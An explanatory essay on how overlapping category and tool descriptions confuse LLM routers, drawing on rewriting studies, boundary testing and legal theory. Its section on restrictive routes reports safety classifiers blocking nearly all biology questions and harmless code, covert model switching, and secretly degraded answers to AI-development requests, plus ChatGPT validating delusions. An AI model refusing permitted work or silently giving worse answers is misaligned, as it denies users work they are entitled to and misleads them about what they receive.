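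Tool descriptions can include exclusions like those in the customs tariff. *JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a system that rewrites tool descriptions automatically. A tool named "search" was originally described as "Perform Google search and get results." The new description mentions the tool's special options, such as country and time filters, and excludes general searches for articles and papers, referring those to another tool, "web_search". Without that referral, the exclusion could leave those searches with no clear tool to handle them.

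Exclusions suit routers that use a language model to compare the whole list, but they could backfire with routers that compare embeddings. Adding "not for contract clauses" to a description puts the words "contract clauses" into it, which may make it more similar to the requests the author wanted to keep out.

The evidence for adding examples is weak. Hasan and colleagues removed the examples from tool descriptions in five tests and found no significant difference, although the success rate fell by 5.5 percentage points in one test and rose by 3 in another. The tests were small, and they didn't include examples chosen to mark the boundary between two tools. A boundary example is probably most useful when it records a decision that readers couldn't infer from the rest of the description.

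Examples matter more to a trained classifier because it has nothing else to learn from. Authors with few real requests sometimes ask a language model to invent more, but an invented request may resemble the wrong category. Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026), in *How DDAIR you?*, look for such requests by averaging the embeddings of each category's real examples. If an invented request is closer to another category's average than to its own, they drop it or ask the model for a new one, naming the category to avoid.

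With five real examples per category, rewriting requests near a category boundary up to three times usually raised the classifier's score by less than one point on two collections with 77 and 150 narrow categories. Dropping those requests worked better on a collection with eight broad categories, raising the score from 75.7 to as much as 81.3 out of 100, but it lowered the scores on the other two. Dropping them also doesn't settle which category they belong in, so a policy author might do better to collect them and decide.

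Dividing categories by one criterion at a time avoids the overlap that comes from mixing subjects with operations. "Contracts", "court judgments" and "statutes" are all types of document, so few documents fit two of them. If operations such as summarizing also matter, the author can divide by document type first and then by operation within each type. None of the rewriting studies tests this method on its own.

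Merging is the simplest fix when two categories lead to the same destination, since the router no longer has to choose between them. However, the author loses the separate counts and has to split the category again if a specialized model becomes available. Merging isn't always possible with tools because other software may depend on their names, which is why Ghoshal and colleagues rule it out.

A residual category covers requests that the other categories miss, but its description should define it in terms of those categories. For example, "Legal requests that fit no other category" can't overlap with them if the router follows it, whereas "General legal help" can.

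### Rewriting the two legal descriptions

Before writing the descriptions, the author has to decide where requests should go, because no wording can express a preference the author doesn't have. Suppose one model is good with contracts, another with other legal documents, and a third is cheap and good enough for general questions. The author should keep these categories separate because each goes to a different model.

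The two specialized models differ in the documents they handle well, so the type of document is a better criterion than the verbs "review" and "analyze":

- Requests about a contract
- Requests about any other legal document

The non-compete request now fits only the first description, because an NDA is a contract whether the user asks about one clause or all of it. "Summarize this court judgment" fits only the second, and it no longer matters whether summarizing counts as analyzing. But "What is an NDA?" used to fit neither description and is now arguably a request about a contract. The author therefore needs a second criterion, which is whether the user has supplied a document, and a residual category for legal requests without one. With a definition and some pointers added, the list looks like this:

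| Category | Description |
|---|---|
| contracts | Requests about a contract the user has supplied, whether the whole contract or one clause. A contract is an agreement that two or more parties sign. For other supplied documents, use other_legal_documents. |
| other_legal_documents | Requests about a legal document the user has supplied that is not a contract, such as a court judgment, statute or will. For contracts, use contracts. |
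| general_legal | Legal requests that do not concern a supplied document, such as explaining a term or drafting a new agreement. |

A careful reader would probably sort the five earlier requests as follows.

| Request | Category | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check the non-compete clause in this NDA | contracts | Settled |
| Summarize this court judgment | other_legal_documents | Settled |
| What is an NDA? | general_legal | Settled |
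| Draft an NDA | general_legal | Settled, if the author wants the cheap model to draft contracts |
| Review the confidentiality section of an employee handbook | contracts or other_legal_documents | Still fails |

The handbook request fails because employees often sign a form to confirm that they have received the handbook, and it is unclear whether this makes the handbook "an agreement that two or more parties sign". The author could add "Treat employee handbooks as other legal documents", but that wouldn't settle the same question about a code of conduct that suppliers sign. The extra sentence is worth adding if people ask about handbooks often enough.

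The new wording removes one overlap but creates another if the list also has a "translate documents" category. "Translate this lease" now fits the contract category too, because it is a request about a contract the user has supplied. The old wording covered only requests to review contract clauses, so it excluded this request. An author who notices the new overlap can fix it by adding "except translation" to both document categories.

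### Longer descriptions

Longer descriptions don't always improve performance. Hasan and colleagues had language models greatly expand tool descriptions to cover each tool's purpose, when to use it, its limitations, its inputs and, in most cases, examples, then tested four models on tasks in six areas, such as finance and web searching. The median improvement in the success rate was 5.85 percentage points, but performance fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and area. The median increase in the number of steps per task was 67%.

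No combination of parts worked best for every kind of task. In the finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 67.5% of the time with descriptions containing only the purpose and the guidance on use, and 57.5% of the time with the full versions, a difference of four tasks out of 40. In tasks about finding places, the full descriptions did best. Hasan and colleagues partly blame unclear statements of limitations for the finance result. One contained a warning that a "contradiction requires disambiguation" before the model relied on certain data, but didn't resolve the contradiction. An exclusion with unclear scope could cause similar trouble.

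These results are about finishing whole tasks, so they don't show how often a fuller description helped a model choose between two similar tools. For three of the four models, the researchers also compared their results with another team's previously published scores, so some of the difference may come from changes in the setup.

### Automated rewriting

*AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Netflix, reports that Anthropic recommends designing tools for language models instead of reusing interfaces built for programmers. Anthropic advises developers to read transcripts of the model at work, have a coding agent revise the tools, and check the result on tasks that the agent didn't use while revising. This advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that any particular wording helps a model tell two tools apart. Anthropic also reported that redesigning an agent's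 tools cut task completion time by 40%, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of overlap.

JTPRO automates much of this work. It runs a model on practice requests, compares the model's tool calls with the correct ones, and has a second model revise the general instructions and the descriptions of tools involved in errors. On a list of 500 tools, it changed 55 descriptions. Of those changes, 28 explained how to fill in an input, such as a country code, and at most 17 stated a preference, excluded a use or pointed to another tool.

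Ghoshal and colleagues tested whether the changes made similar tools easier to distinguish. They grouped tools whose names start the same way, such as those beginning with "get_ip", and compared the embeddings of their descriptions. Similarity fell in only 6 of the 37 groups, and the average reduction across all groups was 0.012. But this isn't a good test of the rewriting, because it doesn't compare "search" with "web_search", whose names start differently, and because a sentence that points to another tool can make two descriptions more alike.

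Accuracy is a better measure. GPT-5 chose the right tool for 73.0% of requests before the rewriting and 82.3% after it. GEPA, a rival method that revised only the general instructions, reached 77.2%. This suggests that the new descriptions account for about half of the improvement, although the two methods also produced different instructions. The test had 121 requests, so JTPRO's lead over GEPA was about six requests. With roughly 1,000 tools, JTPRO led by 1.4 to 3.6 points across the three models tested. On a separate list of 124 business tools, GPT-5 chose the right tool slightly more often with GEPA but filled in the inputs better with JTPRO.

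A rewrite that sounds clearer can also make a router less accurate. In *Dynamic Label Name Refinement for Few-Shot Dialogue Intent Classification*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2025) had small language models rename categories in customer-service datasets. When a model renamed every category once, accuracy fell in 8 of 12 tests, by as much as 7.4 points. One difficulty was that a single name couldn't cover every use of a category. For example, "Getting_spare_card" sometimes needed the name "additional_card_request" and sometimes "duplicate_card_issuance".

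Park and colleagues got better results by renaming categories separately for each request. Their system finds the 20 most similar labeled examples, renames the categories those examples belong to, has the model choose among the new names, and converts its choice back to the original name. This raised accuracy in all 18 tests, by 0.2 to 7.5 points. But the method requires another model call for each request, and the author can no longer check a fixed list of names. Two similar requests might also reach different categories because the model renamed the categories differently.

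One safeguard is to keep an edit only if the router does better when retested. Li, You and colleagues (2025), at Amazon, do this in *Verification-Guided Context Optimization for Tool Calling via Hierarchical LLMs-as-editors*. A language model receives the current descriptions and examples of wrong choices, then proposes replacements. With the best editing model, accuracy in choosing tools rose from 71.5% to 84.0% on one benchmark. On another, with different models, it rose from 69.1% to 96.9%.

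Some of this improvement has little to do with overlap. On the first benchmark, a request could require several calls to the same tool, and an answer with the wrong number of calls counted as an error. One published edit specifies that a product-lookup tool accepts a single product per call. That would help with a request about two products, but it wouldn't help a router choose between two legal categories. The benchmark's test requests also needed tool combinations that appeared in the training requests, so the results don't show how well the edits work on new kinds of requests.

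An edit can also look better by luck, so Ravichandran and colleagues ran every test task 30 times with the old tools and 30 times with the new ones, and compared the results with a paired permutation test. This test randomly swaps the "old" and "new" labels within pairs of results many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. Their system raised the success rate on a set of telecom tasks by 7.25 points, the only statistically significant improvement in their main comparison. An adapted version of DRAFT, an earlier method that rewrites only descriptions, made results on those tasks significantly worse.

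Their system can edit a tool's code as well as its description, for example to return a more useful error message. A version that could edit only descriptions did substantially worse in two of the three areas tested, although it also started with less information about past runs. A router's categories have no code to edit, so results from systems that edit both may overstate how much rewording can help a router.

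### Showing the model fewer options

Another approach keeps the descriptions unchanged but shows the model only some of them at a time. Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, list what information each tool needs and what it produces. If a user asks to move a dentist appointment, the system can't update the appointment until it has the ID. It therefore first shows the model only the search tool, which produces the ID, and then only the update tool.

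| Tools shown at each step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 83% |
| The 5 closest by keyword | 61% |
| The 10 closest by keyword | 72% |
| Every tool whose required information is available | 65% |
| Only the next tool needed | 99% |

The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks because a model that receives one tool has no choice to make, and the researchers supplied the goals and the facts about each tool that the filter relied on. The keyword results are more useful because they show that a shortlist can omit the right option while keeping several that merely sound right. The benefit of filtering also varied by model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate rose from 48% to 94%, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools.

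A legal assistant could use the same idea to hide both document categories when the user hasn't supplied a document. The router would then have to send "What is an NDA?" to the general category, however it interpreted the descriptions. This wouldn't help the router distinguish contracts from other legal documents, since both categories require a document.

### Testing requests near the boundary

Ordinary requests may not reveal whether two descriptions overlap, because most of them are easy to place. A test should concentrate on requests near the boundary. An author can find some in past traffic, ask a language model to invent others, and look for requests whose embeddings are about equally close to two categories. The test itself has four parts:

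1. Two people label the requests separately, using only the descriptions. They can answer with a category, "both" or "neither". At least one of them should be someone who didn't write the descriptions.
2. The router sorts each request ten times with nothing changed.
3. The router sorts each request ten more times, with the categories in a different order each time.
4. The router sorts each request with several paraphrases of the descriptions, keeping the order the same.

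Changing the order and wording separately lets the author estimate the effect of each, as Li and colleagues did in their study of tool metadata. Someone should also check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning.

The same measure of agreement works for all four parts. If n answers to a request include n₁ for the first category, n₂ for the second and so on, the share of pairs of answers that agree is

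A = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

If ten runs split seven to three, A is (42 + 6) / 90, or 0.53. Averaging A over all the requests gives one figure for each part of the test. For the two people, this average is the share of requests they labeled the same way. Two people guessing between two categories would agree about half the time, so that share should be read with some caution.

Suppose the router's average agreement is 0.98 when nothing changes, 0.80 when the list order changes and 0.95 when the wording changes. List order is then a much bigger problem than wording or ordinary variation between runs. The results for individual requests show what to fix.

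| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Both people answer "both" | Overlap | Add an exclusion or a precedence rule |
| Both people answer "neither" | Gap | Widen a category or add a residual one |
| The people give different answers | A vague or ambiguous term | Define the term |
| The people choose the same category, but the router varies between identical runs | A near tie for the model, or a high temperature setting | Lower the temperature and make the difference between the categories clearer |
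| The people choose the same category, but the router's choice depends on the order | The difference is too weak for the model to outweigh position | Put the difference at the start of each description |
| The people choose the same category, but the router's choice depends on the wording | The router relies on particular words, or a paraphrase changed the meaning | Check the paraphrase, then replace the words that mislead the router |
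| The router always chooses a category that both people reject | The model interprets a term differently, or lacks context that the people have | Add the missing context |

If both people say the request fits both categories, the author still has to decide where it should go, even if the router chooses the same category every time.

After fixing a description, the author should test it on boundary requests that were not used in the fix, because the new wording may handle only the known examples. The test should also include some ordinary requests, in case an exclusion now rules out requests that used to be easy to route.

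### The cost of checking every pair

A list of n categories has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 categories have 190. Writing five boundary requests for each pair would produce 950 requests. If two people each spent 30 seconds labeling every request, they would work about 16 hours in total. Running the router 30 times on each request would take much less time, about 24 minutes for 28,500 decisions at the 51 milliseconds per decision that DigitalOcean reported for Arch-Router.

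The author can skip pairs of categories that lead to the same destination. If the 20 categories were divided evenly among four models, this would leave 150 of the 190 pairs. Larson and Leach's coverage measure could help rank the remaining pairs, and the compiler checks in vLLM Semantic Router could flag some of them, but neither can show that a pair is safe.

Exclusions also make the prompt longer. If every category had a note about each of the others, 20 categories would need 380 notes. At 15 words each, that would add 5,700 words to every request to the router. Some agent developers already complain about prompt length. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) mentions prompts of about 11,700 tokens, 40% of them instructions for MCP tools. It is better to write exclusions only for pairs that fail the test. JTPRO added exclusions to just 5 of its 500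 tools.

Adding a 21st category creates 20 new pairs and can change how the router handles requests that already fit the old categories. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which models called tools less accurately as the list grew or as similar tools joined it. To check for such errors without labeling any requests, a policy author can run last month's requests through the old and new lists and review only those that changed category. Requests that moved into the new category may belong there, but a move between two old categories is more suspicious because neither description has changed.

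## How precise a specification for machines can be

Adding a sentence about employee handbooks to the rewritten legal categories would have left the same doubt about where a supplier's code of conduct belongs. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether rules can ever be written precisely enough to remove all such doubts, mostly using the example of a ban on vehicles in a park.

### Vehicles in the park

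In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) considers a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart calls the clear cases a word's core of settled meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. A toy car doesn't come labelled as a vehicle or a non-vehicle, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the rule covers it.

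A longer rule could list bicycles and roller skates, but no list would be complete. Hart gives two reasons in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. First, lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts. Second, their aim is partly unsettled, because they can't weigh interests in situations they haven't imagined. They decided that quiet matters more than letting cars in, but they never compared quiet with the pleasure of children in electric toy cars, so they have to make a new choice when the first one arrives.

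Policy authors have the same two problems. Suppose an assistant has one category for contracts and another for reviewing code, and a user submits a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically. It arguably fits both descriptions, and an author who had only paper agreements in mind may have no preference for the router to discover. Hart calls this open texture, and it can create overlaps between categories that used to be clearly distinct.

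It doesn't explain every double match, though. The request to check a non-compete clause was in the core of both original legal descriptions, and rewording them removed that overlap completely. An author could remove all overlap from a list by adding "only if no category above fits" to each description. The router would still have to judge whether each description fits, and the order might not suit requests the author hadn't thought of. Better drafting can reduce the number of these borderline and unforeseen cases but can't eliminate them.

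The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought Hart's account relied too much on the meaning of single words. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Fuller's counterexample, in which a group wants to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without considering the rule's purpose.

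The law firm from the earlier examples could face the same difficulty. Its category for legal documents exists to keep clients' papers in the building. A published court judgment is clearly a legal document, but anyone can read it online, so the reason for the category doesn't apply. A more exact definition of "legal document" wouldn't help, because the compliance officer should have defined the category as client information instead.

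### Deciding in advance or case by case

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyzes the precision of laws in terms of cost. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers decide its content before anyone drives, whereas "drive with reasonable care" is a standard because a court decides what it required only after the fact. Rules usually cost more to create than standards but less to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the officials who judge them.

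If a rule costs W more to write than a standard, and saves d on each of n decisions, it is worth writing when

nd > W

Suppose the author would need two hours to decide where handbooks belong, add a sentence and retest the router. Without the sentence, someone spends an average of three minutes per handbook request on corrections. Adding it would therefore save time only after 40 requests, which would take more than three years at one handbook request a month.

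Kaplow separates the choice between a rule and a standard from the amount of detail. "Contracts longer than ten pages" is a rule with very little detail, while "documents that need special care, given their value, their deadline and the parties involved" is a fairly detailed standard. An author can therefore make a description longer without making it more precise.

Unlike a court, a router takes about as long to apply a vague description as an exact one. Judges and lawyers notice a vague law because it makes work for them, but the harm from a vague description appears as misrouted requests. Much of that harm falls on requesters, and an author who saved two hours of drafting may never learn of it.

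### One crime under two laws

Legal institutions sometimes leave an overlap in place. The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Batchelder* (1979) concerned a convicted felon who had received a gun, which was a crime under two parts of the same 1968 act. One part allowed up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine, and the other up to two years and a $10,000 fine. Prosecutors charged Batchelder under the part with the longer sentence, and the trial court imposed the full five years.

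An appeals court held that the defendant could receive no more than two years. It argued that courts should resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in defendants' favor, and that the two-year limit was Congress's latest decision on the penalty. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, finding no ambiguity because each law clearly stated what it prohibited and what the penalty was. The laws overlapped without being unclear, much like the two descriptions in the NDA example.

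The Court also pointed out that the appeals court's solution would have strange effects. Only the part with the five-year limit covered ammunition, so a felon could have received five years for a single bullet but only two for a gun.

Congress had passed the two-year provision as a last-minute amendment, and its sponsor said it would add to the other part without taking anything from it. Nobody seems to have decided which penalty should apply when both fit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *General Versus Specific Statutes* says that Congress rarely makes clear how a general and a specific statute relate, and that courts have often rejected the argument that a later specific statute repeals a general one. *Lex specialis* is therefore less dependable here than the maxim suggests.

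The Supreme Court let the prosecutor choose which law to charge under. The prosecutor may consider the penalties but may not choose on the basis of race, religion or another arbitrary classification. A judge then sets the sentence within the limits of the chosen law. The appeals court had worried that two people could face different maximum sentences for the same conduct. The Supreme Court replied that prosecutors have much the same discretion whenever the evidence supports either of two different charges. This comparison is better evidence that such discretion is normal than that it is fair.

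Even so, an identifiable official makes the choice, and a defendant can challenge it if the grounds were improper. No official is involved when Arch-Router picks one of two matching categories. A policy author who wants to keep an overlap could likewise send requests that match two categories to a named person, at least when the stakes justify the delay.

### Tests of written rules for AI behavior

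AI companies also write rules in plain language for how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its the Model Spec. In a training method called constitutional AI, a language model judges which of two answers better follows a written principle, and its judgments become training data. If judges interpret a principle differently, the training depends on which judge the company used.

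He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often models disagree about whether a response follows a rule. They turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution into rules and asked five open models whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations.

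Unanimity among five judges is a demanding test. If each judge independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, all five would agree in only about half of the conversations, because 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. For the judges to disagree in 85% of conversations, each would have to depart from the usual verdict about 32% of the time, which is a much more serious problem.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to keep the rule and tell the judges how to read it, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. They tested 12 such instructions, adapted from legal practice, on the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the judges had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did so on others.

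The other remedy was to reword the rule. One model proposed new wordings, and a second model judged them 12 times, using a different reading instruction each time. The measure of disagreement was entropy, which for yes-or-no verdicts is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of "yes" verdicts. H is 0 when all the verdicts agree, 1 when they split evenly, and about 0.41 when they split 11 to 1. The table paraphrases the rules and gives the average over 5,000 conversations.

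| Original rule | Revised rule | H before | H after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
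| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but the first revision also made the rule less demanding. A cake recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so under the original rule a strict judge might fail it and a lenient one might pass it. Under the new rule, every judge can pass it, and can also pass a response that describes torture without opposing it. He and colleagues acknowledge that this revision changed the meaning, although they mix up the old and new versions in their discussion. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change.

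The last two revisions are hard to explain as gains in precision, since "prioritize actions that reduce" is no more exact than "minimize". Perhaps the new wording just led the judge to give the same verdict on ordinary conversations unrelated to the fate of humanity. A rule that every response satisfied would get a perfect score of zero. As He and colleagues warn, consistent judgments may not match what the rulemaker intended. The same model was also the judge during both the rewriting and the final test, so other models might agree less.

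Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases in which written principles conflict. They had models write more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs. Twelve models answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores.

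They then had three models grade the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. A majority of the graders found fault with all five answers in 9.7% of the cases where the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. The researchers reason that if very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. For example, refusing a request might violate the principle of assuming good intentions, while complying might violate a safety principle.

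This reasoning is plausible for some cases, but at least one answer passed in about 90% of even the most disputed ones. The graders were also unreliable. Any two of them agreed 72% of the time on average. Since they found fault with about 40% of answers, they would have agreed 52% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42

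on a scale where 1 is perfect. If an objection from any one grader was enough to fail an answer, all five answers failed in 49.4% of the most disputed cases instead of 9.7%.

Many of the graders' disagreements came from the wording of the spec. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. One grader passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while another failed it on the grounds that leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. A rule on whether omissions can count as inaccuracies could settle this.

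### Conflicting principles and overlapping categories

A request that fits two categories causes trouble only because the router has to choose one destination. By contrast, principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" both apply to nearly every request. They conflict only if no response can satisfy both, and usually one can.

A model can also compromise between principles. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested other ways to stay safe. A router that returns only one category name can't do this, and the category it doesn't choose has no influence on the answer.

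*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on training legal AI with formally verified law, describes a related distinction by the legal theorist Robert Alexy between subsumption (classifying the facts under a rule and deducing the result) and balancing (weighing competing considerations). Routing is mostly subsumption, while conflicts between principles require balancing. The two rulebook studies are therefore good evidence that models interpret vague wording differently, but they don't show how often a router mishandles a double match.

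However, a request that matches two categories can have requirements that no single available model meets. The law firm may have no model that is good with contracts and also runs on its own computers, and rewording the categories won't change that.

### Routes that restrict the requester

Some categories exist to limit what a requester can get. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to The Decoder, OpenAI presented this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress".

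By the end of the month, the category was broader. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that the system might switch models when conversations "touch on sensitive and emotional topics". That could cover a request for help with a breakup scene in a novel, which is also plainly creative writing. The system routed each message separately, and ChatGPT identified the active model only when asked.

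OpenAI had serious reasons to err on the side of caution. TechCrunch's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (2025) links the routing system to incidents in which ChatGPT validated users' delusions, and to a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenage boy who had talked with it for months. But many paying users objected that the company was overriding their choice of model without their consent, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025).

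OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 3 update to the default model reduced inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. As the default model gets better at handling distress, the exact boundary of the category matters less.

Anthropic drew an even broader category when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that classifiers checked each prompt first, and flagged prompts either went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 or were refused. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. It expected many false positives (harmless requests that the classifiers flag) but considered them worth accepting because misuse could be catastrophic.

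A calculation shows how such a broad category can make sense. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 biology questions are dangerous, and answering one does 1,000 times as much harm as sending a harmless question to a weaker model. If diverting a harmless question counts as one unit of harm, answering everything does 10,000 units and diverting everything does 9,990, even though 99.9% of the diverted questions are harmless. The result depends on the developer's estimate of the danger, while legitimate users bear most of the burden of diversion. A classifier that could separate the two kinds of question would be better than either policy.

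The safeguards affected programmers too. it-daily reports that words such as "security", "unsafe" and "hook" in ordinary code could trigger a refusal or a switch to the older model. "Unsafe" is a standard term in the programming language Rust. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had already found that larger models refused a harmless request for Rust code using the term, while smaller ones answered it.

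One group of safeguards was invisible at first. It covered requests that seemed related to developing advanced AI models, including attempts to train another model on Fable's answers. Researchers objected that secretly worse answers could distort their evaluations, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026). Anthropic apologized and made the switch to Opus 4.8 visible. In a statement quoted by Willison, it explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. It now considered the choice of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

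As Anthropic's explanation indicates, precise category descriptions carry a risk on restrictive routes that they don't on ordinary ones. Someone with a contract question wants to reach the right model, so a precise description helps both the requester and the policy author. But on a restrictive route, someone trying to misuse a model can use a precise public description to stay just outside the category. A vague description makes this harder, but it also prevents an honest biologist from predicting which questions will go through.

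In *Batchelder*, the Supreme Court repeated that criminal laws must give ordinary people fair notice of what they forbid. Being routed to a weaker model is much milder than prison, but people still need to know when a restriction affects them. A visible notice with a reason, which Anthropic promised to provide through its API, meets much of this need without publishing the exact boundary.

Sometimes no wording can separate harmless requests from dangerous ones, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. The router then needs more information about the requester. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is starting to consider "account trust signals" for its newer models. These signals could reduce false positives, although a legitimate user with a new account might still get a worse answer than a user with an established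 account.

### Exact rules, decided cases and judgment

Writing more exact rules works well for frequent requests when the author knows where to route them. But Hart objects that fixing a word's meaning in advance decides future cases "in the dark". For example, the earlier definition of a contract as "an agreement that two or more parties sign" excludes terms of service that people accept by clicking a button, which the author probably didn't intend.

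This objection is weaker for routers than for laws because, if someone notices a mistake, a policy author can change the description the same afternoon, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. A greater worry is that the author may choose wording because it is easy to apply, as may have happened with the rule about torture.

Another option is to add interpretive rules and decided cases. Reading instructions generally reduced disagreement in the experiment by He and colleagues. Cases on which graders disagree are good candidates for a ruling. But Hart points out that interpretive rules are also made of general words, so they need interpretation too.

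Cases have a different weakness, which is that the reader has to work out which of their features matter. In Hart's example, a father takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave, and the boy has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used, or that the hat went under the seat. Similarly, if a description includes the ruling that employee handbooks belong with other legal documents, the router has to work out which feature of a handbook mattered. If the author added the reason, "because the employer sets the terms and nobody negotiates them", the router could also apply the ruling to a supplier's code of conduct.

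A policy author can also leave room for the model's judgment. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that when language models judged whether someone had broken a rule, both the rule's text and its purpose affected their answers, as they do for people. Changing the prompt and the answer scale shifted the judgments but didn't remove this pattern. If the law firm's description explained that the category exists to protect clients' papers, a capable router might recognize that a published judgment doesn't need protection.

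*Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that models' judgments about what legal terms cover partly match people's, but that models can give implausible answers when they have to say yes or no. This is a reason for caution, because a router's choice is similarly forced.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object more broadly, in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, that when a term has several legitimate meanings, a language model may settle on one without the discussion through which people would normally decide which applies. People and institutions settle meanings too, but a model can apply its choice to a huge number of cases, users tend to treat its output as final, and there is usually no procedure for appeal. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", instead of having people review each book.

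Their argument is conceptual, and they accept that models often need a single meaning to be useful. The argument applies most strongly to disputed terms that restrict people, such as "sex acts" or "sensitive topics", and less to the NDA, since few people have a stake in what "analyze" means. They also cite the view that some vagueness in traffic rules makes drivers pay closer attention, but nothing suggests that a vague description has a similar effect on a router.

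Judgment is unavoidable the first time something new arrives. An author who hasn't imagined a smart contract can't have written a rule for it, and there is no earlier case to follow. The author can decide where the next one should go, and write a rule if many more arrive, but only after learning that the first one was doubtful. Arch-Router's output doesn't show that a case was doubtful.
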